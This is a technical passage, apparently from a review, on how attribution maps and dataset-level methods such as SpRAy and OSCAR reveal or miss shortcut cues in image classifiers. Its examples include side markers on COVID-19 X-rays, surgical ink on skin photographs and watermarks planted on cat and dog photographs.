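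The data had already made DeGrave and colleagues suspicious before they made any maps, according to an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they work. Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset also did much worse, although all the Spanish images came from one region. The researchers tried using simpler networks and counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Neither change closed the gap.

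They then used Expected Gradients, a pixel-level method, to see what the networks relied on. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should, but many highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, or the diaphragm. Maps of positive images often highlighted the shoulders too. The researchers had suspected that the networks were recognising an image's source, and the maps suggested that they did so using features like these.

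DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test these cues. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Change in odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from the positive image added to the negative one | +13.85 | about 1,000,000 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |
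| Marker from the negative image added to the positive one | −5.63 | about 280 times lower | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | about 700 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |

These effects are large, but each comes from a single example, so we can't tell from them how often a marker determines the diagnosis. The random patches are a useful control because they show that an edit of that size doesn't always change the output as much.

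DeGrave and colleagues also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the lungs in ways that resembled real signs of disease, but they also often added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. This result supports the attribution maps, but it can't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs because the generators changed many things at once.

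This case makes the best use of attribution maps of any here. The researchers suspected a shortcut because of how the data had been put together, confirmed a problem on outside images, used maps to find specific cues, and edited those cues to measure their effect. But the outside images may have hidden part of the problem. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a network that used position could keep some of its advantage on the images from Spain. Shortcuts could therefore account for more than half of the performance.

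Janizek says in the Allen School's article that a network may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems only become clear across many images. SpRAy applies this idea by grouping the attribution maps of a whole dataset, in cases such as the copyright tags on horse photographs.

### Ink and scale bars on photographs of skin

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues tested how this ink affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles. This significantly lowered the classifier's specificity, the share of harmless moles it identifies as harmless.

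The evidence here is the change in the diagnoses, which doesn't depend on an attribution map. The network probably learned to associate ink with melanoma because doctors mark worrying moles more often than others, so the two tend to appear together in training images. But the change in the scores doesn't prove this, because an unfamiliar violet line could also confuse a network that had never learned that association. Checking how often ink appears with each diagnosis in the training images would help to distinguish the two explanations.

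A later experiment by the same group added scale bars, the small rulers that cameras and software put on medical photographs. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the network caught, did not change significantly. But with four of the scale bars, specificity, the share of harmless moles that the network did not mistake for melanoma, fell to between 0% and 43.9%, Physician's Weekly reports. The researchers recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for a network unless developers have taken steps to counteract the effect.

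These experiments show how many diagnoses the artefact changes, which a map can't show by itself. Someone has to think of testing ink or scale bars first, though a map could in principle suggest the idea.

### Race in chest X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, with AUCs above 0.9 in several datasets. A network trained to diagnose disease could use the same information and do worse for some groups of patients. *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* (Konate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2025) applied eight attribution methods to find which parts of the X-ray a race classifier uses.

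Each map was tested in two ways. The network should predict race correctly from the highlighted area alone, and it should predict incorrectly when that area is removed. When the highlighted area covered 30% of the image, only RISE passed both tests. This is some evidence for removal methods, but the tests favour RISE because it computes its scores in much the same way.

The result is also hard to interpret, because networks can predict race from many different parts of an X-ray, and even the distribution of grey levels carries some information about it. If the cue is nearly everywhere, almost any 30% of the image might be enough, so passing the first test is weak evidence of where the cue is. The second test is more informative if the network fails because the evidence is gone rather than because the altered image looks strange. Konate and colleagues also urge caution with such maps, because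 there is no known correct answer to compare them with and the network may sometimes use low-level features of the image.

This network was trained to predict race, just as Zech and colleagues' network was trained to predict the hospital, so race cues are not a shortcut for it. The maps show where such cues might be, but we would need a separate test to find out whether a diagnostic network uses them.

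### Spurious features in ImageNet

In most of the medical cases, researchers suspected a shortcut from the start. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, too many for anyone to think of every cue in advance, so researchers have used attribution maps to look for shortcuts class by class.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined individual units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. For each class, they selected the units that contributed most to the class score and made heat maps of where each unit responded. People then looked at the photographs with the strongest responses and judged whether the highlighted part belonged to the object. They could identify irrelevant cues this way without suspecting them beforehand.

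Neuhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, combined units into a few components per class and inspected these in a similar way. One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, and one for "freight car" responded to graffiti. They then collected photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Classifiers still labelled pictures of feeders without birds as "hummingbird". This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a map that highlights a feeder, because the feeder in the map could be next to the bird.

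Both methods explain units or components inside the network before they explain a class score, so they can show the feeder separately from the bird. An ordinary map for "hummingbird" would mix the two.

Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) extended the search for shortcuts to models that learn without labels, in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images should get similar lists. It produces no class score to explain, so they used a version of LRP that explains why the model treats two images as similar. One medical model could treat two X-rays as similar because both had text on them. A classifier built on that model can inherit the shortcut, even if its developers choose their labels carefully.

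Kauffmann and colleagues also examined models that detect defects in manufactured goods. Some models relied on fine, high-frequency noise across the image and missed more defects when a different resizing method removed it. To detect this reliance, the researchers had to score how much frequencies, as well as locations, contributed to each prediction.

### Maps that seem to show the absence of a shortcut

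Researchers also use maps to argue that a network has no shortcut, which is much harder to support. In 2026, *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* presented Grad-CAM maps for 15 test cases, which highlighted lung tissue and nodules and avoided text, artefacts and the body's outline. The paper concludes that the network's 98% accuracy comes from medically relevant features rather than spurious correlations, and that this supports regulatory approval.

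Fifteen maps can't support that conclusion. A marker that affects one X-ray in fifty would probably not appear in any of them. A difference in scanner texture within the lungs could also influence the network, and the maps would look the same. The paper notes that Grad-CAM is too coarse to distinguish benign from malignant nodules, so the maps don't show that the network uses the right feature of a nodule.

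*Comparing code-free deep learning models to expert-designed models for detecting retinal diseases* shows XRAI maps of retinal scans for two networks, one of them built without programming. Both sets of maps mostly highlight the same structures, such as the edges of a hole in the retina or pockets of fluid, and they expose no artefact. This is encouraging, but the networks classified all the scans shown correctly, and a shortcut may be easier to notice in errors, as with the husky in the snow. Some of the agreement may also arise because both sets of maps share XRAI's segment borders.

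A map that highlights areas outside the expected region doesn't necessarily reveal a shortcut. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) compared Grad-CAM maps with boxes around diseased areas. The average AUC was 82.7% for networks trained on images of 256 by 256 pixels and 84.2% at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The paper suggests that networks trained on the smaller images can't detect small abnormalities and have to use spurious features instead. This is plausible, but a map may also miss the box because its grid is too coarse or because the network uses a real sign of disease outside the box.

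### Which kinds of cue the maps found

Most of the cues that ordinary maps revealed have a definite place in the image. Researchers found several others by different means.

| Kind of cue | Example | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Snow behind wolves | Planted, then shown with LIME |
| Markers and text | Metal tokens and side markers on X-rays | Class activation maps, Expected Gradients |
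| Accompanying object | Bird feeders with hummingbirds | Maps of components inside the network |
| Position of the patient | Shoulders near the top of an X-ray | Expected Gradients, then edited images |
| Ink and scale bars | Photographs of moles | Changed diagnoses |
| Inverted colours | Emergency department X-rays | Looking through the images |
| Sharpness and contrast | COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset | Networks trained to detect one kind of cue |
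| High-frequency noise | Manufactured goods | Scores for frequencies |

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported the sharpness and contrast cues. Its "shortcut detectives" are networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective can tell the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, that property predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals compiled. The method needs a list of properties to check, but it can detect a cue that has no location.

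Like the sepia tone, the last three cues in the table would be hard to detect with an ordinary attribution map. If an X-ray is slightly sharper all over, the map might highlight the ribs and the edges of the lungs, where sharpness is easiest to detect, and a radiologist could reasonably take that as evidence of a sound diagnosis.

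## How can maps from a whole dataset be combined to find a shortcut?

An attribution map can look fine because its image doesn't contain the shortcut cue, as Delzer and Bender warn in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). If a fifth of all horse photographs carry a copyright tag, someone who checks ten random maps has an 11% chance of seeing no tagged photograph. If only one photograph in fifty has the tag, the chance is 82%, and it is still 13% after a hundred maps. Someone who looks at a single map may also mistake noise for a shortcut, and needs other maps to check whether an odd mark recurs.

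Several methods therefore combine the maps of a whole dataset, but they differ in how much the user has to know beforehand. SpRAy doesn't require the user to suspect a shortcut, Global Saliency requires an outline of the suspected artefact in every image, and OSCAR requires a label for the suspected attribute.

### SpRAy and the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) in 2019. It starts with an LRP map for every image in a class and shrinks the maps, which saves time and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. Each shrunken map is a list of numbers $h_i$, and one common way to score the similarity of two maps is

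$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, two maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. SpRAy keeps only each map's links to its nearest neighbours, so the maps form a network.

The next step, spectral clustering, looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Let $S$ be the table of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. SpRAy computes the eigenvectors of

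$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

that have the smallest eigenvalues. If the network consists of separate pieces, $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each piece, and the matching eigenvectors can be chosen to be constant within every piece. Each map's entries in these eigenvectors serve as its new coordinates, which puts maps from the same piece at the same point. Real networks are rarely so tidy, but similar maps still end up close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then separate them, or a person can draw the groups by hand on a two-dimensional plot. Someone finally looks at a few maps from each cluster and decides whether the model has a good reason for its answer.

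Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. Their classifier was a linear model that used Fisher vectors, an older technique for statistically summarising small patches of an image. SpRAy sorted the maps for "horse" into four clusters. In one, the relevance fell on a horse and rider, in another on hurdles and other riding surroundings, and in the other two on a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture. One of the copyright-tag clusters contained portrait photographs and the other landscape ones, probably because the tag sits in a different place in each format.

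About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. Removing it stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the answer to "horse". These edits established the shortcut, which the clusters alone could not have done, since horse-and-rider pictures also form a cluster. Researchers now often call such a model a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

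The tag was an easy case because it always appeared in nearly the same place. The similarity formula compares maps position by position, so a logo whose position varies between images would produce maps that look unrelated. Delzer and Bender describe a partial remedy, clustering relevance scores from a deeper layer of the network. Different channels there often respond to different patterns, so the scores may also distinguish cues that overlap in the image, such as a texture and a colour cast.

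### Global Saliency and ink on skin

If someone already suspects an artefact, there is no need to wait for it to form a cluster. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, measured how much attribution fell on surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions. They had 12,563 photographs, trained a model on nine tenths of them and measured the ink scores on the rest. A segmentation network marked the ink pixels $A(X)$ in each photograph $X$. They then averaged the pixel scores $g_{ij}$ over the ink,

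$$m(X) = \frac{1}{|A(X)|}\sum_{(i,j)\in A(X)} g_{ij}(X),$$

and averaged the result over the photographs of each diagnosis. Like XRAI's ranking, $m$ measures the score per pixel, not the total.

The amount of ink differed between diagnoses in the original training data:

| Diagnosis | Photographs with ink |
|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% |
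| Other | 66% |
| Melanoma | 58% |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 58% |
| Nevus (mole) | 48% |

Pfau and colleagues also trained a model on a selection in which 66% of the photographs of every diagnosis had ink. This model's ink scores varied less between diagnoses, with a variance of 0.003 instead of 0.007, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.33$).

In the model trained on the original data, ink scored highest for melanoma. Pfau and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the unequal amounts of ink across diagnoses. Their numbers fit that explanation poorly, because ink was less common with melanoma than with most other diagnoses. A model that had learned these frequencies should treat ink as a sign of actinic keratosis. They also suggest that ink resembles dark skin pigment, which would explain the result better, but they did not test this.

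Whatever the cause, the model does seem to rely on ink. As they included photographs with higher ink scores, accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis and fell for the other diagnoses, which we would expect if the model counts ink as evidence for those two. They also replaced everything except the ink with the photograph's mean colour, and the original model still gave the same diagnosis for 52% of the photographs. Some of those diagnoses may have been "other" from the start, which would be a reasonable answer when the lesion is missing.

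### OSCAR: comparing three models

A patient's sex can act as a shortcut too, but nobody can draw an outline around it. OSCAR (ordinal scoring correlations for attribution representations) instead trains a model to recognise the attribute and checks whether the audited model relies on the same parts of the image. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use three models:

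- The audited model performs the task, for example recognising blond hair, and may have learned from skewed data.
- The balanced model performs the same task but learned from data in which the label and the attribute are roughly unrelated.
- The attribute model predicts the attribute, for example gender, from the same balanced data.

OSCAR makes an attribution map of every test image for each model and averages the scores within each region. The regions must be the same for all images, and can be grid blocks, superpixels computed once from the average of all the images' edges, or the areas of an anatomical atlas. OSCAR then ranks the regions within each image, with 1 as the most important. For each model, it lists the median rank of each region over all images.

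Simply correlating the audited model's list with the attribute model's list would be misleading, because two face classifiers may both ignore the background for good reasons. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation. It predicts each of the two lists from the balanced model's list by linear regression and correlates what the predictions miss. With residuals $e_T$ for the audited model and $e_S$ for the attribute model,

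$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r e_{T,r}\,e_{S,r}}{\sqrt{\sum_r e_{T,r}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r e_{S,r}^2}}.$$

Each region's product $e_{T,r}\,e_{S,r}$ measures how much that region adds to the correlation. OSCAR scales these products so that their absolute values sum to one, which produces a map of the regions that contribute to a suspected shortcut.

An invented example with five regions shows what the correction does. Models X and Y both recognise blond hair, and we want to know whether either uses gender.

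| Region | Balanced model | Gender model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Eyebrows | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Forehead | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Jaw | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The plain correlation with the gender model is 0.4 for model X and 0.7 for model Y, so both look somewhat suspicious. But the balanced model's ranks also correlate with the gender model's, at 0.5, and with model X's, at 0.8. The product of these two correlations is 0.4, which accounts for all of model X's similarity to the gender model, so model X's partial correlation is exactly 0.

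For model Y, the regression on the balanced model predicts a rank of 3.4 for the jaw. The actual rank is 1, so the residual is −2.4. The gender model's residual for the jaw is −1.5, and the product is 3.6. The full calculation looks like this:

| Region | Residual, model Y | Residual, gender model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Eyebrows | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Forehead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
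| Jaw | −2.4 | −1.5 | 3.6 |
| Background | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The products sum to 5.0, and the squared residuals sum to 8.4 and 7.5, so the partial correlation is $5/\sqrt{8.4\times7.5} = 0.63$. The jaw contributes the most, as it should. The background contributes the second most, even though both models rank it last, because both rank it even lower than the balanced model's list predicts. An OSCAR map can therefore highlight a region that neither model uses much.

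### OSCAR on faces, X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three datasets with heavily skewed training data. They trained the audited face model, for example, on 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. They made the maps with Grad-CAM.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Partial correlation, ResNet-50 | Partial correlation, InceptionV3 |
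|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, faces | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI, brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | not tested |

The ranges cover different grids and superpixels, but some narrowness is expected because every way of dividing the image starts from an enlarged copy of the same Grad-CAM map, which has only 7 by 7 cells for a ResNet-50 at this image size. Enlarging the map also gives neighbouring regions similar scores. OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, so its p-values are probably too small.

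Better evidence comes from changing the training data. Achara and colleagues raised the number of blond men and non-blond women from 25 to 2,000 each, out of 10,000 photographs. The partial correlation fell steadily and ended below zero. When they did the same with sex and fluid on the X-rays, the correlation fell towards zero. They suggest that it became negative only on the faces because gender cues appear in specific parts of a face, while signs of sex, such as the shadow of breast tissue, spread over much of an X-ray.

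They also tested how well a simple classifier could predict gender from the face models' internal features. Its AUC was 0.98 for the most skewed ResNet-50 and 0.97 for the balanced one, although the balanced model did far better on the rare groups. The partial correlation separated the two models much better.

### Correcting the model at test time

OSCAR's maps can also help correct the audited model without retraining it. A second map shows where the audited model agrees with the balanced one after accounting for the attribute model. Subtracting this map from the shortcut map gives positive values where the shortcut dominates and negative values where the task does. The correction multiplies the features in these two kinds of region by different factors just before the network's final pooling step. Achara and colleagues chose the factors on three quarters of the test images and measured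 accuracy on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter was held out.

| Dataset and network | Worst-group accuracy before | After | With shuffled maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The worst group is the combination of label and attribute with the lowest accuracy. The gain of 54 percentage points on CelebA is large, and the shuffled maps show that it depends on where the features change. The correction did almost nothing on the X-rays, perhaps because the fluid and the signs of sex can both appear in many places. Achara and colleagues did not try the correction on the brain scans, where the correction map would first have to be fitted to each patient's brain.

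The correction needs extra data, since choosing the factors took about 750 test images with known groups. The whole method also needs a named attribute and enough balanced data to train a second model. If that second model is good, people could use it instead of the audited one. OSCAR is most useful when balancing would mean throwing away much of the data, because it can help show whether the imbalance does harm.

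A high correlation also doesn't prove that two models use the same cue. One model might use the colour of the hair and the other its length, and the hair would rank first for both. The balanced model corrects for this only if it uses the region for the same reason as the audited model. Finally, a region has to show the same thing in every image, as it does in centred faces but would not in holiday photographs of horses.

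### Sorting the images into shortcut groups

One list of ranks for a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (August 2026) compute OSCAR's two partial correlations for each image separately instead of averaging over images. They keep the regions that contribute positively to each correlation, which gives every image a shortcut map and a task map. An algorithm then groups the images by both maps.

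The experiments used two algorithms to combine the maps. K-means puts each image into exactly one group. Non-negative matrix factorisation describes each image as a mixture of a few recurring patterns, $V \approx WH$, where the rows of $V$ are the images' maps, the rows of $H$ are the patterns and $W$ contains the weights. None of these matrices can contain negative numbers, so patterns can add up but never cancel. Most experiments used eight patterns. On CelebA, nine of the ten images that best matched one pattern showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the model misclassified nine.

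To test whether the groups help an auditor find errors, the researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used these rates to pick the riskiest fifth of the other half. A random fifth would contain 20% of the errors. The table compares matrix factorisation, which nearly always found more errors than K-means, with picking the images where the audited model's map agreed least with the balanced model's. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, and "after" means after a correction much like OSCAR's.

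| Dataset and network | Errors found, groups | Errors found, low agreement | Gap before | Gap after | Gap of balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT | 64% | 65% | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| CelebA, ResNet | 59% | 64% | 28 | 20 | 5 |
| CheXpert, ViT | 57% | 61% | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| CheXpert, ResNet | 40% | 43% | 41 | 41 | 12 |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 48% | 46% | 42 | 32 | 6 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet | 74% | 80% | 24 | 19 | 3 |
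| Camelyon17, ViT | 43% | 55% | 32 | 29 | 11 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | 46% | 54% | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| ISIC2019, ViT | 40% | 44% | 38 | 31 | 14 |
| ISIC2019, ResNet | 32% | 35% | 25 | 24 | 11 |

Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto land or water, Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from several hospitals, and ISIC2019 contains skin lesions from two collections.

The groups concentrate errors well, but the single agreement score did better in nine of ten cases. The strength of the shortcut correlation alone predicted errors poorly, and on Camelyon17 it found slightly fewer than chance. Some of the agreement score's success may come simply from the two models predicting different classes. Each map explains the class its own model predicted, so when the models disagree, their maps explain different classes. This disagreement is itself a warning sign, because the balanced model is usually right more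 often on the rare groups. The baselines do not include a direct comparison of the two models' predictions, which would be an obvious test.

Unlike an error score, the groups show what the suspected cue looks like. On Waterbirds, the birds covered 13% of the image area. In the maps for the whole dataset, 58% of the strongest task regions fell on birds, compared with 8% of the strongest shortcut regions. Masking an eighth of each image partly confirmed this. Covering task regions lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by 13 to 27 percentage points, while covering shortcut regions changed it by less than two.

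The correction multiplied the features in shortcut regions by factors as low as 0 and those in task regions by factors as high as 2. With the group maps, it reduced the gap for all ten models, but usually by much less than balanced training did. Repeating it five times helped the vision transformers further, cutting the gap on CheXpert by 20 points in total, but widened the ResNet's gap there by 6 points. Weakening the shortcut regions alone did not reliably help on Camelyon17 or ISIC2019, where differences in staining, colour and resolution can cover the whole image.

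### Can SpRAy's clusters replace labels?

Many methods for correcting a model need to know which training images contain the cue. Since few datasets record this, an auditor might use SpRAy's clusters as labels. Delzer and Bender tested the idea under deliberately hard conditions, with a ResNet-18 and five tasks:

| Dataset | Intended cue | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, artificial images | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
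| CelebA Smiling | Smile | How opaque an added watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer | Colour cast of two hospitals |
| Follicles, ovarian tissue | Number of cell layers | Size of the follicle |

They used Follicles as it was and made two versions of every other dataset. In the first, both classes were skewed, so that 98% of one class had the cue and 98% of the other did not. In the second, one class was skewed and the other was split evenly. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare combination of class and cue appeared in eight training and two validation images.

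SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares, mislabeling three of 1,000 images when both classes were skewed. It did much worse on the other datasets. In the watermark data with both classes skewed, it marked 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, but only six of them did. Delzer and Bender got no usable labels for the other version of the watermark data or for either version of CelebA Blond. On Camelyon17 with both classes skewed, they got labels for only one class.

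Even the good results took a lot of work, because automatic clustering of the maps almost never produced usable labels. The researchers tried many settings and drew most clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters. Heat maps that looked sensible did not always cluster well. Good clustering seemed to require maps that were similar within a group and different between groups, which is hard to achieve with so few examples of a rare combination.

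In some of these failures, SpRAy may have found a different shortcut. On Camelyon17, it grouped images with a black bar, which appeared only in images of healthy tissue. On CelebA Blond, it grouped faces by background colour. The models could have been using these cues, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for them and did not investigate further. Their study therefore shows that SpRAy often misses a chosen shortcut, but not how often it finds others.

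### What the labels did for correction

Delzer and Bender then applied five correction methods to the same biased models:

- DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from every combination of class and cue.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the highest loss.
- P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) finds the direction $v$ in the network's features that corresponds to the cue. It replaces the features $a$ of every image with $a - vv^{\top}(a-z)$, where $v$ has length one and $z$ is the average for images without the cue. All images then have the same value along $v$.
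- RR-ClArC (right reason ClArC) uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) generates slightly altered images that change the model's answer. If a teacher decides that the true class is still the same, the altered image joins the training data with its original label. A smiling face whose watermark fades would be one example.

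The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. CFKD needs no labels for the cue. For the other methods, accuracy with true labels comes first, followed by accuracy with SpRAy labels where these were usable.

| Dataset, skewed classes | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
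| Squares, one | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, both | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, one | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond, both | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, one | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, both | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
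| Camelyon17, one | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

SpRAy labels usually improved the models less than true labels did, and with RR-ClArC on Follicles they made the model worse. P-ClArC was the most dependable of the methods that need labels. It improved every model with either kind of label, though sometimes only slightly.

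Small differences in the table mean little, because chance alone can evidently produce a difference of 7 percentage points. Delzer and Bender chose the settings of the four label-based methods by average accuracy on the validation images. With two validation images for a rare combination, getting one more of them right raises that average by 12.5 points. On Squares with both classes skewed, RR-ClArC did 7 points better with SpRAy labels than with true ones, although the two sets of labels were almost identical.

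CFKD had the highest average in six of nine cases, but unlike the other methods, it had help from a teacher network trained on balanced data. This network stood in for a human expert, who would have to judge thousands of altered images. Bender also helped develop CFKD. DFR normally uses images the model has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images. The model already classified most of these correctly, so there was little left to learn from them.

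## How often do attribution maps raise false alarms or miss a shortcut?

An attribution map raises a false alarm when it highlights a cue the model does not rely on, and it misses a shortcut when it fails to highlight a cue the model does rely on. Researchers can count these errors only if they know which cues a model uses, so they plant a cue in the training images of some networks and leave it out for others. In such tests, pixel-level maps highlighted conspicuous marks almost regardless of whether the network had learned to use them, and mostly failed to show a blurred background. Fewer tests have included region-based methods, and the results are mixed.

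### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, started with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels. They made three versions of this dataset using a pale, translucent watermark, a Q-shaped logo with some text:

- Informative: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
- Uninformative: half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
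- Absent: none of the photographs has it.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the average AUC.

| Watermark in training | Test: informative | Test: uninformative | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned a shortcut, because their AUC fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Those in the second row did equally well on all three tests. The networks in the third row were trained on images without the watermark, but it still hurt their performance somewhat.

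Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each of 1,440 test photographs, one with the watermark and one without, and explained the networks' outputs with five pixel-level methods. These were Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients much as Integrated Gradients does) and Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backprop. For each map, they calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

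$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of 1,983 pixels that the logo and text cover, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $|a_i|$ is the absolute score of pixel $i$, averaged over the three colour channels. A value of 2 means the watermark's pixels score twice as high as the average pixel.

The watermark stood out in the maps for all the networks. If the maps reflected which cues the networks had learned to associate with a label, it would have stood out only for the first group. These results are averages for photographs of cats with the watermark; the averages for dogs were slightly lower.

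| Method | Informative | Uninformative | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

In the copies without the watermark, the same pixels had average scores between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark scored highest for the networks trained without it. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, gave it a score of 1.79. The results were similar when the watermark appeared in a random place in each photograph.

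Across all three groups of networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in its relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps respond mainly to salience, how strongly something stands out in the image.

The figure of 2 or 3% understates the maps' sensitivity because it pools photographs with and without the watermark. The published means and standard errors suggest a share of about 11% for Integrated Gradients and 20% for LRP-αβ among marked photographs alone. That is still little help to someone inspecting a map. A person who knew the watermark's relative importance in one Integrated Gradients map could correctly guess whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training about 64% of the time, compared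 with 50% by chance.

### Bright pixels and large numbers

Image files normally store black as 0 and white as the highest value. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with this scale reversed. The photographs still looked the same, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its pixels for all three groups of networks. With Integrated Gradients, it did so for the two groups trained on watermarked images and had no visible effect for the third.

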